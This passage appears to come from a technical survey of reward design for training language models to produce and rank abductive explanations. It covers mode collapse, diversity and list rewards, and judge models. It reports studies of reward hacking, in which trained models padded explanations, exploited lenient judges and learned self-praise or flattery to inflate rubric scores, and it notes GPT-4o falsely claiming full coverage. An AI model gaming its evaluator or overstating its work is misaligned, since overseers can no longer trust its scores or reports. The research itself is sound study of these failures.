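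They also recorded whether each check tended to score explanations too high or too low, and did a short trial run to see how often all the answers in a group earned the same reward. Together, these measurements predicted what kind of failure training would produce, but didn't reliably predict how large the loss would be. The sufficiency check led to padding, while the check on the decision soon gave every answer full reward, so the model stopped learning from it.

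### What each guard can wrongly reject

| Guard | Empty hypothesis it stops | Sound hypothesis it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted assumptions | "The lawn is wet" | A cause the designer forgot to list |
| Consistency | "It rained and it did not rain" | A hypothesis that corrects a mistake in the given facts |
| Minimality | "Everything about the request" | Two causes that really acted together |
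| Held-out observations | A table of the visible data | A reasonable hypothesis that later evidence refutes |
| Renaming | A list of the eastbound trains | "Amy is a cat" |

The narrowest way to prevent restatement is to forbid the observation itself as a hypothesis, a condition logicians call non-triviality. If the observation is "the lawn is wet", this rules out that statement without excluding any real cause, but it still allows "there is water on the grass" if the background contains a rule linking the two. Restricting hypotheses to a list of permitted assumptions rules out both. Using both restrictions need not make checking much harder. *The More the Merrier* (2026) shows that, for one simple logic, verifying a hypothesis under both is in the same complexity class as testing entailment.

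Consistency is harder to require when the given facts may be wrong. Haak, Koopmann and colleagues (2026), in *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics*, give a simplified medical example. A patient has passed out, and one glucose sensor gives a high reading while another gives a low one. The background says that glucose can't be both high and low, so combining it with the two readings produces a contradiction, which entails everything. They therefore consider the largest consistent sets of facts, each of which keeps one reading and drops the other. An insulin overdose explains the coma only if the high reading is right, whereas ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes, explains it with either reading. A cautious check accepts only ketoacidosis, and a more permissive one accepts both.

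When the given facts already conflict with each other, a designer could require that the hypothesis add no new conflicts. Haak and colleagues note that even this can be too strict, because when a hypothesis conflicts with a given fact, the fact may be the one that is wrong.

Held-out observations work well when there are many similar cases, such as trains or number pairs. They are harder to find for a single event like Brad's whistling at the fountain. The designer could withhold one detail of the story and test whether the hypothesis helps predict it, but a sound explanation may have nothing to do with that detail.

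Minimality reduces "everything about the request" to the features that matter, but it doesn't rule out "something happened to the lawn", which has no parts to remove. A solver would reject this hypothesis because it doesn't entail a wet lawn, but a lenient judge model might accept it. The designer can ask the judge whether the hypothesis would also explain a dry lawn, and reject it if so. This test could also reject a real cause that rarely produces its effect, such as syphilis, which rarely leads to paresis.

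Another option is the judge in Salimi and colleagues' CEDAR-GRPO, which lists every detail in the observation, including times and places, and checks whether the reasoning explicitly connects each one to the hypothesis. A vague claim should score badly unless the model learns to write a plausible connection for every detail. The judge may also penalise a good explanation for leaving out irrelevant details, such as the fountain being downtown.

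## Should the reward ask for one explanation or several?

Even if a reward accepts every sound hypothesis and rejects every empty one, a model can earn the full reward on the heavy ball example by always answering "The ball is red". Answering that the ball is iron would earn the same reward, but training tends to push a model towards a single answer. That may be fine for a user who needs one explanation, but not for one who wants to compare alternatives.

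### Why a model repeats one valid answer

Suppose a model gives eight answers about the ball. Four say red, two say iron and two are invalid. A reward for validity gives each of the six valid answers the same GRPO advantage, about +0.58. But the update applies it four times to red and twice to iron, so red gains more. The next group will probably contain more red answers, which strengthens red again.

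Moya and colleagues described this loop for two accepted answers, one of them wrong. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to maximising the average reward. Using an idealised version of training, they argue that collapse onto one answer is inevitable and that encouraging exploration only delays it. When all sound answers earn the same reward, though, the narrowing slows as the model stops making mistakes.

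d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the narrowing on ModeBench, a set of tasks with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph. For each answer, a program reports whether it is correct and which solution it uses. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, then the chance that two correct answers differ is

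$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

A model whose sound answers are 90% red and 10% iron scores $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$, compared with 0.5 for an even split.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement-learning methods on five kinds of task, and this score fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

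The strongest models tested also give few different answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Many known solutions were still not found after up to 512 attempts. None of these tasks is abductive, and without earlier versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare, we can't tell how much this kind of training reduced the variety of its answers. But an abductive reward that accepts any valid hypothesis has the same structure as the reward for colouring a graph.

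### How much of the admissible set do models find?

Chen and colleagues built HypoSpace to measure this. They ask a model for $N$ hypotheses and compute three scores. Validity is the share of the $N$ hypotheses that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier hypothesis, whether or not they are valid. Recovery is the number of different valid hypotheses divided by the size of the admissible set.

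For example, a block puzzle with four filled squares and five blocks has four valid structures. Suppose a model proposes one of them twice, another once, and an invalid structure with a floating block. Its validity and uniqueness are both 3/4, and its recovery is 2/4. Accuracy alone would not show that the model had missed half of the answers.

Three models from 2025 did very well when the sets were small. Chen and colleagues then gave them larger sets and asked for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses. The table shows recovery on the block puzzle and on a second task, in which the model proposes cause-and-effect diagrams that fit experimental results.

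| Model | 27 block structures | 125 block structures | Hardest original causal task | 160 causal diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 75.2% | 99.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 64.8% | 99.2% | 72.4% |
| Grok 4 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 99.8% | 57.7% |

Validity was at least 99.8% in every case, so almost all of the lost recovery came from repetition.

Chen and colleagues explain why repeated sampling can be such a slow way to cover a set. Suppose a model gives $K$ favourite hypotheses with a total probability of $\alpha$. After $N$ independent samples, the expected number of different valid hypotheses is at most

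$$K + N(1-\alpha)$$

If a model puts 99% of its probability on five of the 81 structures in the three-layer block puzzle, it will find at most 5.81 of the 81 structures, on average, in 81 samples. To find 40, it would need at least 3,500 samples on average, even though every answer might be valid.

This argument doesn't fully explain the results in the table, because the benchmark shows the model its earlier proposals, so the samples are not independent. With independent samples, even a model that chose evenly among 125 or 160 valid hypotheses would often repeat itself by chance and recover only about 63% of them. Five of the six results on the larger sets are above 63%. The models' remaining repetitions may partly reflect trouble keeping track of a long list, as well as a preference for certain answers.

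The Boolean formula task gives clearer evidence of a preference. In its hardest version, none of the seven models recovered any valid formula with four or five operators, though they found many simpler ones. Across the three models tested with triple the number of samples, the change in recovery ranged from a gain of 1.8 percentage points to a loss of 9.9. On the instance with 40 valid formulas, GPT-4o stopped after finding nine and wrote that it had covered all the possibilities.

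Some of this missing variety may not be useful, since those 40 formulas give at most eight different output tables. If a reward counts every structure as a new hypothesis, a model can get more reward by rewriting one rule in several ways.

### Making rare answers worth more

One way to keep several hypotheses in use is to reward the less common ones more. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. In the group of eight, half of the answers are red, so each red answer receives $1/0.5 = 2$. A quarter are iron, so each iron answer receives 4. Unsound answers still receive 0.

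The average reward is now 2, which gives red an advantage of 0, iron +1.41 and the unsound answers −1.41. The update therefore reinforces iron without rewarding red for being common. In the idealised theory, equally good hypotheses can end up with equal probabilities.

On three HypoSpace tasks, ordinary GRPO recovered 16.0% of the causal diagrams, 31.6% of the block structures and 9.5% of the Boolean formulas. Dividing the rewards raised these figures to 43.9%, 90.0% and 60.7%, but the gains depend on the settings. On the causal task, groups of four recovered only 17.6% of the diagrams, because four answers are too few to show which hypotheses are rare. Groups of 32 recovered only 25.6% with the setting that worked best for groups of 16.

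The method also increases the reward for rare mistakes that the check accepts. If one answer in eight says that the ball is heavy "because it weighs a lot", and a lenient judge accepts it, that answer gets twice the reward of an iron answer that appears twice. A reward for rarity therefore needs a reliable validity check. It also needs to recognise paraphrases, or a model can make an old answer look new by rewording it.

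d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and prevent the model from forgetting. When it first finds a particular solution, they store the answer, then regularly train on one stored example of each solution. Common and rare solutions get equal practice. In a small Qwen model, the version they call Re:Max raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO, and the effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high.

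They also tested whether the extra solutions were useful by collecting eight answers and then removing an option from the problem, such as a colour or an ingredient. The models trained on stored solutions were more likely to have already given an answer that still worked. The equivalent in an abductive task would be learning that the ball is blue and already having the iron explanation. But storing solutions can't help with a hypothesis the model never finds.

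### Paying for a list

Both methods make the model's answers more varied when someone asks repeatedly. A user who asks once still gets one explanation. Puri and colleagues instead train a model to give $K$ different answers in one response. If $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of reference answers and $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ are the model's answers, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]$$

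For the heavy ball with $K = 2$, "red, iron" earns a reward of 2 and "red, blue" earns 1. "Red, red" earns 0 because any repeated answer cancels the whole reward.

With one reference and one answer, this reward is the ordinary exact-match reward. With one reference and several answers, it is pass@K, which equals 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the list. If there are at least as many references as places in the list, a model can earn the maximum by filling every place with a valid answer. If there are fewer references than places, the best list contains every reference and fills the remaining places with wrong answers.

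Letting a model list several explanations helps even when a dataset stores only one reference, because the model no longer has to predict which explanation the annotator preferred. If annotators choose red 70% of the time and iron 30%, a model that lists both always gets a reward of 1, while a model that gives only one gets at most 0.70 on average.

Puri and colleagues tested the method with $K = 3$ on DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can fit each patient, and on MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems. The table compares models trained to give one answer with models trained to give three. The paper's "correct per set" metric measures how many answers in a set are right, apparently as a share on DDXPlus and a count out of three on MBPP.

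| Training and use | DDXPlus, correct per set | DDXPlus, top-1 accuracy | MBPP, correct per set | MBPP, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.35 | 0.49 |

On DDXPlus, training for three answers raised the set score from 0.62 to 0.79 but lowered top-1 accuracy, which for a list is the accuracy of its first answer. The list format may cause much of this drop, since the model trained for one answer shows the same drop when prompted for three. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so training doesn't favor putting the best one first. A designer could give a larger reward for a correct first answer, though this might make the rest of the list worse.

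Both scores rose on MBPP, and training for three answers beat both the untrained model and the model trained for one answer. The gain is less impressive because the single-answer baseline was weak. The model trained to write one program had a top-1 accuracy of only 0.29, while the untrained model reached 0.34 when prompted for three programs.

### What the list still needs

The reward for DDXPlus still uses exact string matching, but it compares the model's answers with a set of references. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with nine reference diagnoses, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and "Possible NSTEMI / STEMI", a medical label for a possible heart attack. A model that wrote "heart attack" would get no credit for that answer. In one response, the trained model listed pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), pneumonia and tuberculosis. An embolism can cause sudden chest pain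 and coughing up blood, and this patient has both. But it isn't among the nine references, so the model got credit for only two answers.

The method therefore reduces false rejection only to the extent that the valid hypotheses are already known, as they are in ProofWriter, and nobody has a complete list of them for everyday explanations.

A validity check can replace the reference set. MBPP does this by running each program against tests, so a correct program earns credit even if it isn't in a reference set. It is still hard to decide which programs count as different. Puri and colleagues measure this by comparing syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. Two programs in their example check whether two numbers have the same number of digits by converting both to text and comparing the lengths. The measure counts them as different answers, although they differ only because one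 stores the text in variables first.

A fixed list length can also force a model to include wrong answers. In AbductionRules, where each observation has one correct single-fact explanation, a list of three must contain at least two wrong answers. The reward doesn't subtract anything for them, so the model would have no reason to leave out a weak candidate even if the format allowed shorter lists.

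On DDXPlus, most patients have enough reference diagnoses for longer lists to remain useful. In a separate series of training runs, the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 0.78 with two diagnoses to 0.62 with five. The average number of correct diagnoses still rose from about 1.6 to 3.1, so about half of the added diagnoses were correct. Whether the longer list is worthwhile depends on how bad it is for a doctor to consider a wrong diagnosis and how bad it is to miss a right one.

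### A confidence for each answer

Confidence scores can make a padded list easier to use. In a second version of the method, the model gives each answer a confidence $q_i$ between 0 and 1. The reward subtracts a Brier penalty, the average squared difference between each confidence and the result. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

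Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Stating a confidence of 1 gives an expected squared error of 0.30, because the answer is wrong 30% of the time. Stating 0.7 gives $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, the lowest value possible. The model gets the highest expected reward by reporting the true probability, and a user can ignore candidates with low confidence.

This worked well on DDXPlus. Puri and colleagues used the stated confidences to estimate how likely each list was to contain at least one correct diagnosis, then compared the estimates with the results. Adding the penalty during training reduced the average gap from 0.13 to 0.02. The set score barely changed, falling from 0.79 to 0.77.

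The confidences were much less reliable on HotPotQA-Modified, a question-answering task from which the researchers had removed some of the necessary information. Each question had one correct answer, and the list of three contained it less than 30% of the time. Yet the model's confidences tended to add up to 1, as though one of its answers had to be right. The average gap was 0.44, barely below the 0.47 without the penalty. An abductive model could make the same mistake by dividing all its confidence among the causes it has thought of, leaving none for a cause it has missed.

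The penalty also can't correct errors in the references. If they omit pulmonary embolism, the model learns to give it low confidence even when it fits the symptoms. The model's confidence then predicts whether a diagnosis is in the references, which is useful only if the references include the right diagnoses.

### Charging for wrong causes

A different scoring rule discourages padding by penalising every wrong addition. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems had to find the direct causes of real news events. Each question came with a set of documents and four possible causes, one or more of which could be correct. For a flood, heavy rainfall would count as a direct cause, but a long-term warming trend would not.

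A system scored 1 for selecting exactly the correct causes, 0.5 for selecting only some of them, and 0 if it selected any wrong cause. So if the correct causes were A and B, selecting only A scored 0.5, while selecting A, B and C scored 0.

We can work out when it pays to add an uncertain cause. Suppose a system is sure that A is correct and thinks B is correct with probability $p$. If it chooses only A, its expected score is $1 - p/2$. If it chooses both, its expected score is $p$. Adding B pays only when

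$$p > 1 - \frac{p}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{2}{3}$$

Under the list reward from Puri and colleagues, B would be better than a repeated or certainly wrong answer if it had any chance of being correct. Here, a cause may not be worth including even if it is more likely right than wrong.

The teams responded to this incentive. Cao and colleagues report that many used thresholds, majority votes or separate checks of each option to avoid selecting too many causes. The winning system scored 0.95. The second-placed team scored 0.91 with a system that judged each option separately and was designed to avoid false positives.

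Under this rule, a system that never gives more than one cause can still score fairly well. Of the training and development questions, 43.58% have several correct answers. A system that always chose exactly one correct cause would score 0.5 on these and 1 on the other 56.42%, for an average of about 0.78. A designer who mainly wants complete sets would need to give less credit for partial answers.

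Some causes that the scoring treats as wrong additions may also not be clearly wrong. Three annotators rated each event's causal relation to the event in question as absent, moderate or strong. Their agreement was 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Cao and colleagues discarded cases in which all three disagreed, but a majority decision can still reject a cause that one careful reader accepted. With this scoring rule as a training reward, a model could lose the credit for several clear causes by adding a disputed one.

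### Scoring a set without references

*GEAR* scores a set of programs on their predictions, without using reference answers. Consistency is the strict test, described earlier, of whether a program fits the observations. Generalizability is the share of a larger collection of inputs for which a program makes a prediction. Diversity measures how much predictions differ between hypotheses.

In the paper's worked example, there are three inputs and two hypotheses.

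| Input | Prediction of hypothesis 1 | Prediction of hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |

Both hypotheses make a prediction for every input, so each has a generalizability of 1. Together, they make one distinct prediction for input 0, one for input 1 and two for input 2. *GEAR* calls the average number of distinct predictions per input $\gamma$-diversity, which here is $4/3$.

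The other diversity score, $\beta$, is the average difference over all pairs of hypotheses. The two hypotheses here share two of their four distinct input-output predictions, so their Jaccard index is $2/4$ and their difference is $1 - 2/4 = 1/2$. Two programs that always give the same outputs have a difference of 0, even if their code looks different, so rewriting a program without changing its outputs doesn't raise $\beta$.

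To train models with these scores, the researchers built about 840,000 pairs of hypotheses written by their nine models. They preferred a program that ran over one that didn't, and a consistent program over an inconsistent one. If both were consistent, they preferred the one with the higher average of generalizability and added diversity. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred hypothesis in each pair more likely.

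The gains were modest, and the starting point was very low. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B followed the required format 14.9% of the time, and only 0.2% of its hypotheses were consistent. Training with a schedule that gave more weight to whichever skill was improving fastest raised these figures to 97.0% and 2.0%. Its first hypothesis was correct on 3.5% of held-out problems, up from 0. Much of this improvement may come from learning the format. Qwen2.5-7B, which already followed the format 98.8% of the time, improved in consistency only from 3.7% to 4.1%, while its $\beta$ score rose from 0.032 to 0.073.

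There is some evidence that diverse predictions are useful in themselves. *GEAR* compared pairs of consistent hypotheses and found that, in most settings, the one with the higher GEAR score was more likely to fit hidden observations. The advantage shrank with more hidden observations. The hypotheses also came from models that had not yet been trained on the score, so the advantage may not hold once a model learns to maximise it.

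A model could get a high score without finding anything useful by listing members of the infinite family of curves that fits the first three observations in the digit-reversal example. Each curve makes a prediction for every number, and no two agree on any input other than 1, 10 and 100, so on new inputs they have perfect generalizability and the highest possible diversity. But nobody would call them good explanations. A reward for diversity therefore also requires some judgement about which hypotheses are plausible.

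The method is also hard to apply to everyday explanations. A program can run on thousands of inputs, but "Brad made a wish with a penny" has no obvious list of inputs and outputs. *GEAR* suggests using language models or other tools to derive predictions and judge whether two predictions mean the same thing. Errors in either step could make paraphrases look like different explanations, or competing explanations look identical.

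### When is a list worth having?

A list is most useful when the next step is to gather more evidence. A doctor can use the candidate explanations to choose tests for the patient who is coughing up blood. Scientists can use competing hypotheses to choose an experiment, just as 12 was a useful input to test because "reverse the digits" and "always return 1" give different outputs for it. The physicist John Platt saw this advantage in keeping several hypotheses, and *GEAR* builds on his idea as well as Chamberlin's.

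More hypotheses are not always better, however. The nine reference diagnoses for that patient include both acid reflux and a possible heart attack, and the list reward gives equal credit for either, although a doctor would much rather miss the reflux than the heart attack. d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that counting solutions does not measure their worth, and that some valid ones may be risky or costly. A reward for diagnosis could give more weight to dangerous conditions, but then a high position in the list would no longer mean that a disease was likely.

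Other users need one answer because they have to act on it. A programmer may want the most likely cause of a bug, and an automated system may be able to try only one repair. Giving them a list leaves the choice to them. Chen and colleagues accept that a model with high validity and low recovery may be good enough when someone needs only a few plausible hypotheses.

Training a model to list several answers and showing only the first has so far worked worse than training it to give one. On DDXPlus, the list version with confidences had a top-1 accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.55 for a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence. The list also takes longer to generate than one answer. A response with three diagnoses averaged 677 tokens in the version without confidences, while three separate responses from the single-answer model used 1,191, or about 397 each. The list uses fewer tokens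 for someone who wants three diagnoses, but a user who wants only one gets a faster and more accurate answer from the single-answer model.

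## How can a reward rank explanations that all fit the observation?

The midnight snack, the burglar and the staged mess would all leave the same crumbs and empty milk carton. A reward that only checks for fit scores all three equally, so it can't teach a model to prefer the snack. To rank them, a designer has to say what makes one explanation better than another, which Harman left vague. Most proposals use some mix of four qualities.

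Simplicity means making few assumptions. Explaining the mess as staged assumes that a housemate ate nothing and had a reason to deceive someone. Coverage is the share of the evidence that an explanation accounts for, so if a laptop is missing too, the burglar explanation covers more than the snack explanation. Coherence is whether an explanation's steps support one another and agree with what we already know. Prior plausibility is how likely the explanation was before anyone saw the table, and housemates eat at night far more often than burglars do. These qualities can conflict. If the laptop is missing, coverage favours the burglar, but prior plausibility may still favour the snack.

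GRPO makes it difficult to use such a score only as a small tie-breaker. Suppose four answers all fit and earn 1, and one of them gets a bonus of 0.01 for quality. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantages are 1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if the other three had failed the check. Whenever every answer in a group fits, the quality score determines the whole update, so any mistakes in the score affect it too. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would keep the bonus small.

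### Counting how much each hypothesis explains

Sun and Saparov measured simplicity in their invented worlds. Each world is a tree of made-up kinds, in which gergits might be a type of dalpist, so a model can't rely on what it knows about real animals. A program builds the full tree, hides some of its facts and lists observations that the hidden facts would explain. A hidden fact may be a property of a kind, the kind an individual belongs to, or a link between two kinds. In the harder version, several facts are hidden, and the average number of given facts rises from 9 in the shallowest trees to about 47 in the deepest.

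An answer has weak accuracy if it explains every observation and strong accuracy if it exactly matches the hidden facts. The third measure, quality, gives credit for hypotheses that do a lot of work. Write $H$ for the model's hypotheses, $H^*$ for the hidden facts, and $\bar{n}(S)$ for the average number of times that the proofs of the observations use a member of the set $S$. If the answer explains everything, then

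$$q = \frac{\bar{n}(H)}{\bar{n}(H^*)}$$

and otherwise the quality is 0. In an example with real animals, the hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times. A model finds the first two, but in place of the third it writes that rats are mammals (used twice) and that squirrels are mammals (used once). It also adds that cats are hairy (used once). Its five hypotheses are used 10 times in total, an average of 2 against the reference's 3, so the quality is 0.67.

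With a single hidden fact and the shallowest tree, all the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden facts, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% to below 50% when the tree was slightly deeper. In the deepest trees, every model explained all the observations in at least a fifth of the tasks, but strong accuracy and quality were very low. The most common mistake was an unnecessary hypothesis. For example, one model proposed that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy, but the second follows from the first because, according to the prompt, dropants are gompers.

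Two models trained with RLVR, o3 and GPT-5.4, did better than Llama3-70B on all three measures. But they explained the observations more often than they found the simplest explanation, and the gap remained when Sun and Saparov changed the prompting method. The models differ in much more than RLVR, so the comparison can't isolate RLVR's effect on simplicity.

Sun and Saparov used the measure only for evaluation, but a designer could easily turn it into a reward. The reference appears only in the denominator, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, and GRPO cancels any constant factor. The designer could drop the reference and reward how often the proofs use each hypothesis on average, as long as a program can find the proofs.

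However, the measure doesn't penalise overly broad hypotheses. In one task, three gergits are moderate, and the hidden fact is that every gergit is moderate. "Every dalpist is moderate" gets the same score because it also explains the three observations with one hypothesis, even though it makes a claim about many unobserved dalpists.

### Scoring several qualities at once

An earlier system, IBE-Eval, works on ordinary English. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) gave language models questions with two possible causes or effects and had them explain each option in if-then steps. IBE-Eval scored both explanations and chose the option with the higher score. The table shows how often each feature alone picked the right option, with ranges covering three models and two datasets, COPA and e-CARE.

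| Feature | How IBE-Eval measures it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A solver can derive the conclusion from the explanation | 51–55% |
| Proof depth | Number of rules the derivation needs | 53–67% |
| Concept drift | Number of nouns that are not in the question | 57–67% |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" entails its "then", according to a classifier | 56–66% |
| Uncertainty | Amount of hedging, such as "probably" | 56–70% |
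| All combined | A linear model fitted on a few examples | 70–77% |

Random guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 as a judge scored 43–63%, and people scored at least 90%. IBE-Eval's scores also matched human judgements more closely than GPT-3.5's did, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.31.

Consistency barely helped distinguish right options from wrong ones because the models could build a valid argument for either as easily. However, explanations of wrong options had derivations about 6% deeper and introduced about 10% more new concepts. Any reward that tests only entailment could fail in the same way, since a fluent model can supply whatever premises the conclusion needs.

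Hedging was the best single feature, because models hedged more when defending the weaker option. It would probably stop working almost immediately as a reward, because a model can delete "probably" without improving its explanation, and the correlation holds only for text from models that weren't being rewarded for confidence. Dalal and colleagues didn't train on their score, and they warn that it doesn't check facts, so a false explanation can still do well.

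### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Salimi and colleagues did train on qualities of this kind. Their CEDAR-GRPO reward is

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

The correctness term $r_{\text{cor}}$ is 1 if the final answer passes its automatic check and 0 otherwise. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scores the written reasoning for coverage and direction. The coverage term $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of the prompt's details that the reasoning connects to the hypothesis. The direction term $r_{\text{dir}}$ is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed.

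They trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,920 examples. The 11 test tasks included everyday explanations, murder mysteries, medical questions and debugging. Some tasks involved no abduction and served as controls. The full reward gave every model its best score on every task.

Correctness alone still accounted for about 4.7 of the 7.4 points gained on average, and the judge's two terms added the other 2.7. In the most striking case, a DeepSeek model's accuracy on murder mysteries rose from 26.4% to 56.4% with correctness alone, and to 57.2% with the judge's terms added. For two of the models, the researchers also tried other kinds of training. The table shows the average change from the untrained model, in points.

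| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying written solutions to the abductive tasks | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correctness reward, general reasoning tasks | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Correctness reward, abductive tasks | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Correctness and coverage | +6.4 | +4.3 |
| Correctness and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| All three | +8.2 | +7.3 |

The same correctness reward lowered the average when the training tasks were not abductive, so the choice of tasks mattered a lot. Coverage or direction alone added at most half a point to correctness, which is too little to interpret with 250 to 400 test items per task. Together they added 2.2 and 3.5 points. It isn't obvious why the two terms help so much more together than separately, and repeated runs would make the result more convincing.

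The extra terms also changed how the DeepSeek model reasoned. It weighed rival explanations 1.22 times per answer before training, 1.16 times after correctness-only training, and 1.53 times after training with the full reward. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not the judge used in training, made these counts, so they don't merely reflect the training judge's biases. But both judges used similar definitions of coverage and direction, and Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is partly circular and that human evaluation would be a better test.

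### What happens to a sound answer that misses the reference?

The coverage and direction terms grade the reasoning, but the correctness term still gives the iron explanation no credit when the reference is red. Suppose four answers each give a different reason why the ball is heavy: it is red, it is made of iron, it is blue, or it is round. If the judge gives all four full marks for reasoning, the reward is 1 for red and 0.67 for each of the others. The advantages are then 1.73 for red and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as under exact match.

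If the judge gives blue and round only half marks, their rewards fall to 0.33. Iron's advantage becomes +0.30, compared with −0.90 for the two unsound answers. Good reasoning can therefore reduce the penalty for not matching the reference, but only if the judge gives low marks to the bad arguments for the unsound answers. A persuasive argument for a wrong answer gets 0.67, twice as much as a matching answer with worthless reasoning. IBE-Eval's results suggest that models are good at writing persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

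The experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Of the 11 test tasks, only NeuLR, which uses abstract facts and rules, requires models to state a missing fact in words. Three of the models gained between 3 and 6 points on it, but its scoring also depends on a stored fact, so the gain doesn't show whether the models found more sound explanations overall.

A different worry is that the direction term's instructions list it as a core flaw to assume an explanation and check whether it predicts the observations. Peirce's schema includes that step: if A were true, C would be a matter of course. The trained model also uses it in the study's own example, where it rejects the shooting star because Brad would then have been looking up at the sky and not into the fountain. In practice the term doesn't seem to have discouraged such arguments, since the DeepSeek model ruled out alternatives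 1.29 times per answer after training, up from 0.79. But a model that tested every hypothesis by its predictions, as a careful scientist might, could get 0 for direction.

### Penalising symptoms that should be there

In medicine, a disease can account for all of a patient's symptoms and still predict others that the patient doesn't have. *Closing the Abductive Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces an Abductive Reasoning Quality Score for diagnosis, based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's feature contrast model. Tversky treated similarity as a balance of shared and unshared features. If $A$ and $B$ are two sets of features and $f$ measures how much a set matters, then

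$$s = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A)$$

where $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. In a diagnosis, $A$ could be the patient's symptoms and $B$ the symptoms that a disease would normally cause. Suppose the patient has a fever and a cough but no rash. Flu and measles both cover the two symptoms, but measles would normally cause a rash as well. If every weight is 1 and every symptom counts equally, flu scores 2 and measles scores $2 - 1 = 1$.

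The idea is similar to the Jaccard index used in the knowledge-graph rewards, which also penalises both missing and surplus items. With Tversky's version, the designer can set a separate penalty for each kind of mismatch. This is useful in medicine, where an absent symptom may be weak evidence against a disease that often occurs without it.

Using the score as a reward for reinforcement learning raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 26%, though the typical gain may be much smaller. Even so, the result suggests that a measure of explanatory quality can provide a useful training signal in a field where experts know which findings go with which disease. In simulated consultations, where a model can order tests, a procedure based on the score improved accuracy and reduced unnecessary tests.

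### A judge with a reference and a judge without one

Judge models can grade explanations in two ways. In AbductionBench, the judge compares the model's explanation with the reference and decides whether both name the same cause. A judge can also read only the observation and the explanation, then decide whether the explanation is good. If the reference is "The ball is red", the two methods would give different verdicts on the heavy-ball explanation.

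| Answer | Judge that compares with the reference | Judge that assesses fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Its colour is red" | Accepts | Accepts |
| "The ball is made of iron" | Rejects | Accepts |
| "The ball is blue" | Rejects | Rejects |
| "There is a lot of mass in the ball" | Rejects | May accept |

The judge that compares answers with a reference errs mostly by rejecting valid hypotheses, as exact match does, but it accepts paraphrases of the reference. It is fairly hard to exploit because the model has to name one particular hypothesis. The judge without a reference can accept any sound alternative, but it has to rely on its own knowledge and preferences, and a model can earn reward by learning those preferences.

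A designer could also have the judge compare the model's explanation with the human one, and reward the model if the judge prefers its answer. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues used comparisons like this to evaluate models on everyday explanations. Used as a training reward, the comparison would allow answers other than the annotator's to count as right, but the reward would still depend on the judge's preferences.

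### How models exploit a judge

A judge's biases can do a lot of damage when a model is trained on its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites several training projects from 2025 and 2026 in which models learned to write longer answers, flatter the reader or praise their own work. Real judges have many such biases at once, which makes each one hard to study, so the researchers added one at a time. A judge graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The training reward was this score, plus 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.

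In six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus. Its training reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 42.8. Ordinary training raised that score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

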